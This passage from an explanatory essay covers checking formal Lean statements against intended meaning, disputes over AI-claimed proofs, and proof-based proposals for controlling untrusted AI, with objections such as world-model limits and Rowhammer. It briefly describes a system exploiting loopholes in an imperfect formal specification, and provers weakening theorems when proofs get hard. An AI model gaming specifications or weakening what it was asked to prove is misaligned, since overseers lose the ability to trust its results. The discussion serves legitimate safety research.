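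The committee's judgement carries some weight here because Jaffe, one of its five members, helped to write the restriction, but OpenAI chose the committee. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in his comments to Mint, but that does not settle whether it meets the prize's definition of existence. Experts can resolve the dispute without mastering the 1,147 pages, by checking which properties of the limit appear in the Lean theorem's statement and definitions. If Woit is right, the claim about the prize is wrong, even though the formal theorem still holds.

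OpenAI's announcement also claimed "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of elementary particles. Woit objects that the theory in question has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. This claim differs from the theorem more than the earlier one does, and a reader needs only a little physics to see the difference.

### How to check a statement

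The most effective precaution is for someone other than the prover to set the statement before the search begins, so that the prover can't weaken the theorem when the proof becomes difficult. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation works this way. People review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and comparator then checks the solutions automatically. Most of the problems use definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of additional set-up, so there is little new material that could contain errors.

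A short formal statement is much easier to check against what was meant, however long its proof is. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the statement of the theorem takes only one or two, and the definitions it uses are elementary. The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills statements depend on many more definitions, and an expert has to read each one.

Public libraries of formal conjectures let many readers check whether the formal statements match what was meant. Google DeepMind's library, Formal Conjectures, includes many of the Erdős problems. Anyone can correct a statement there, which benefits everyone who uses the library. Running provers on the statements also helps, because a suspiciously easy proof often means a condition is missing.

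Some errors are also easy to catch with small additional theorems. An example that satisfies all the premises shows that a theorem is not vacuous, but nobody could supply one for the theorem at the start of this section. Known special cases can test a definition, and proving that two independently written statements are equivalent makes an accidental error in either much less likely. In zkSecurity's contest, running each circuit on one ordinary input would have exposed an entry whose equations had no solution.

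Companies have begun to publish guides for human reviewers of software. *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, presents the axioms, definitions and theorems behind a cryptographic protocol so that readers can compare the Lean versions with the paper. Claude models wrote most of the formalisation, and Dalal and colleagues warn that only people can confirm that it matches the paper.

These precautions protect the statement but do not show that a formal proof follows a published argument. A machine could translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language, but someone would then have to check the translation. *Unit* (Coquand, 2026) offers more direct evidence with a proof checker, also called Unit, that reports which definitions it had to expand at each step. A reader can compare this list with the steps at which the published proof uses the phrase "by definition". An unexplained expansion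 may mean that the formal proof takes a different route, or it may only be bookkeeping. In one case the checker reported 3,708 expansions for a single declaration because the code kept switching between two descriptions of the same object. Using one description throughout reduced the number to 447. Coquand notes that even perfect agreement can't rule out a different argument or a mistranslated statement.

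### Proofs about AI systems

Outside mathematics and games, exact checking is most useful where a task is easy to specify but hard to carry out. In cryptography, for example, the rule for verifying an RSA signature, a common digital signature, takes a few lines of code, but an efficient circuit for it is extremely complex. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen describe a similar task for SHA-256, a standard way to compute digital fingerprints of data. They wrote the specification by hand, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced a circuit with a proof of correctness in a couple of nights. When models later tried to make the circuits more efficient, they had to drop some wrong ideas because they could not prove them correct.

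Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should control advanced AI in the same way. An untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof that it meets human requirements, and a small checker could verify the proof. A sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement, however clever the AI is. Neural networks are too opaque for such proofs, so Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will help extract the algorithms that networks have learned and turn them into ordinary code. Special hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof. They consider this the only approach that can guarantee control over AI more capable than people.

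*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. For a program that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification might require that blood sugar never fall dangerously low.

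The proof is then only as good as the world model. This is Andrew Dickson's central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, while the threats people fear most, such as an engineered virus, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model precisely. Even with a good model, a prediction would need far more data about the present state of the world than anyone can collect. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the physical machines to check that they still matched the proof.

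Computers don't always behave like the models used in proofs. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover this attack. Adding the physics of the memory chip to the model would fix the omission but make the specification much longer and harder to review.

Supporters of proof-based safety have two good replies. First, a world model can allow a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, but the proof then has to cover all of them. For the insulin pump, the range could include every plausible rate at which a patient absorbs insulin. Second, designers can choose guarantees that need very little modelling. A proof that the software never orders more than a fixed dose per hour needs no model of the patient's biology, though it does assume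 that the pump obeys the software.

Both replies involve a trade-off between how much the guarantee covers and how useful the system is. If the guarantee has to cover everything that could happen, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action. An AI system that had to prove that no sentence it writes could contribute to harm would probably have to stay silent. If the guarantee covers less, it may leave out the event that matters. "Harm" also has no agreed formal definition, and a system that searches hard for ways to meet an imperfect one may find a loophole, as the winner of the circuit contest reportedly did. Proofs therefore look promising for particular components, such as cryptography, memory safety and limits on a machine's actions. They look much less promising for showing that a general-purpose AI is safe in the world at large, because nobody has written a specification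 that comes close to covering that.

In November 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that the methods behind the recent mathematical results extend to anything one can definitely test. That includes many tasks without a complete specification, such as making a program run faster on a particular computer. But a physical experiment can take weeks, so a search that needs a million attempts may be feasible in Lean but impossible in a laboratory.

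A definite test result can also leave the important question open, as KataGo's record did before the ring attacks. Tests of an AI system similarly show how it behaved in the situations tested, but no one can definitely test beforehand whether it will behave well in every situation after its release.
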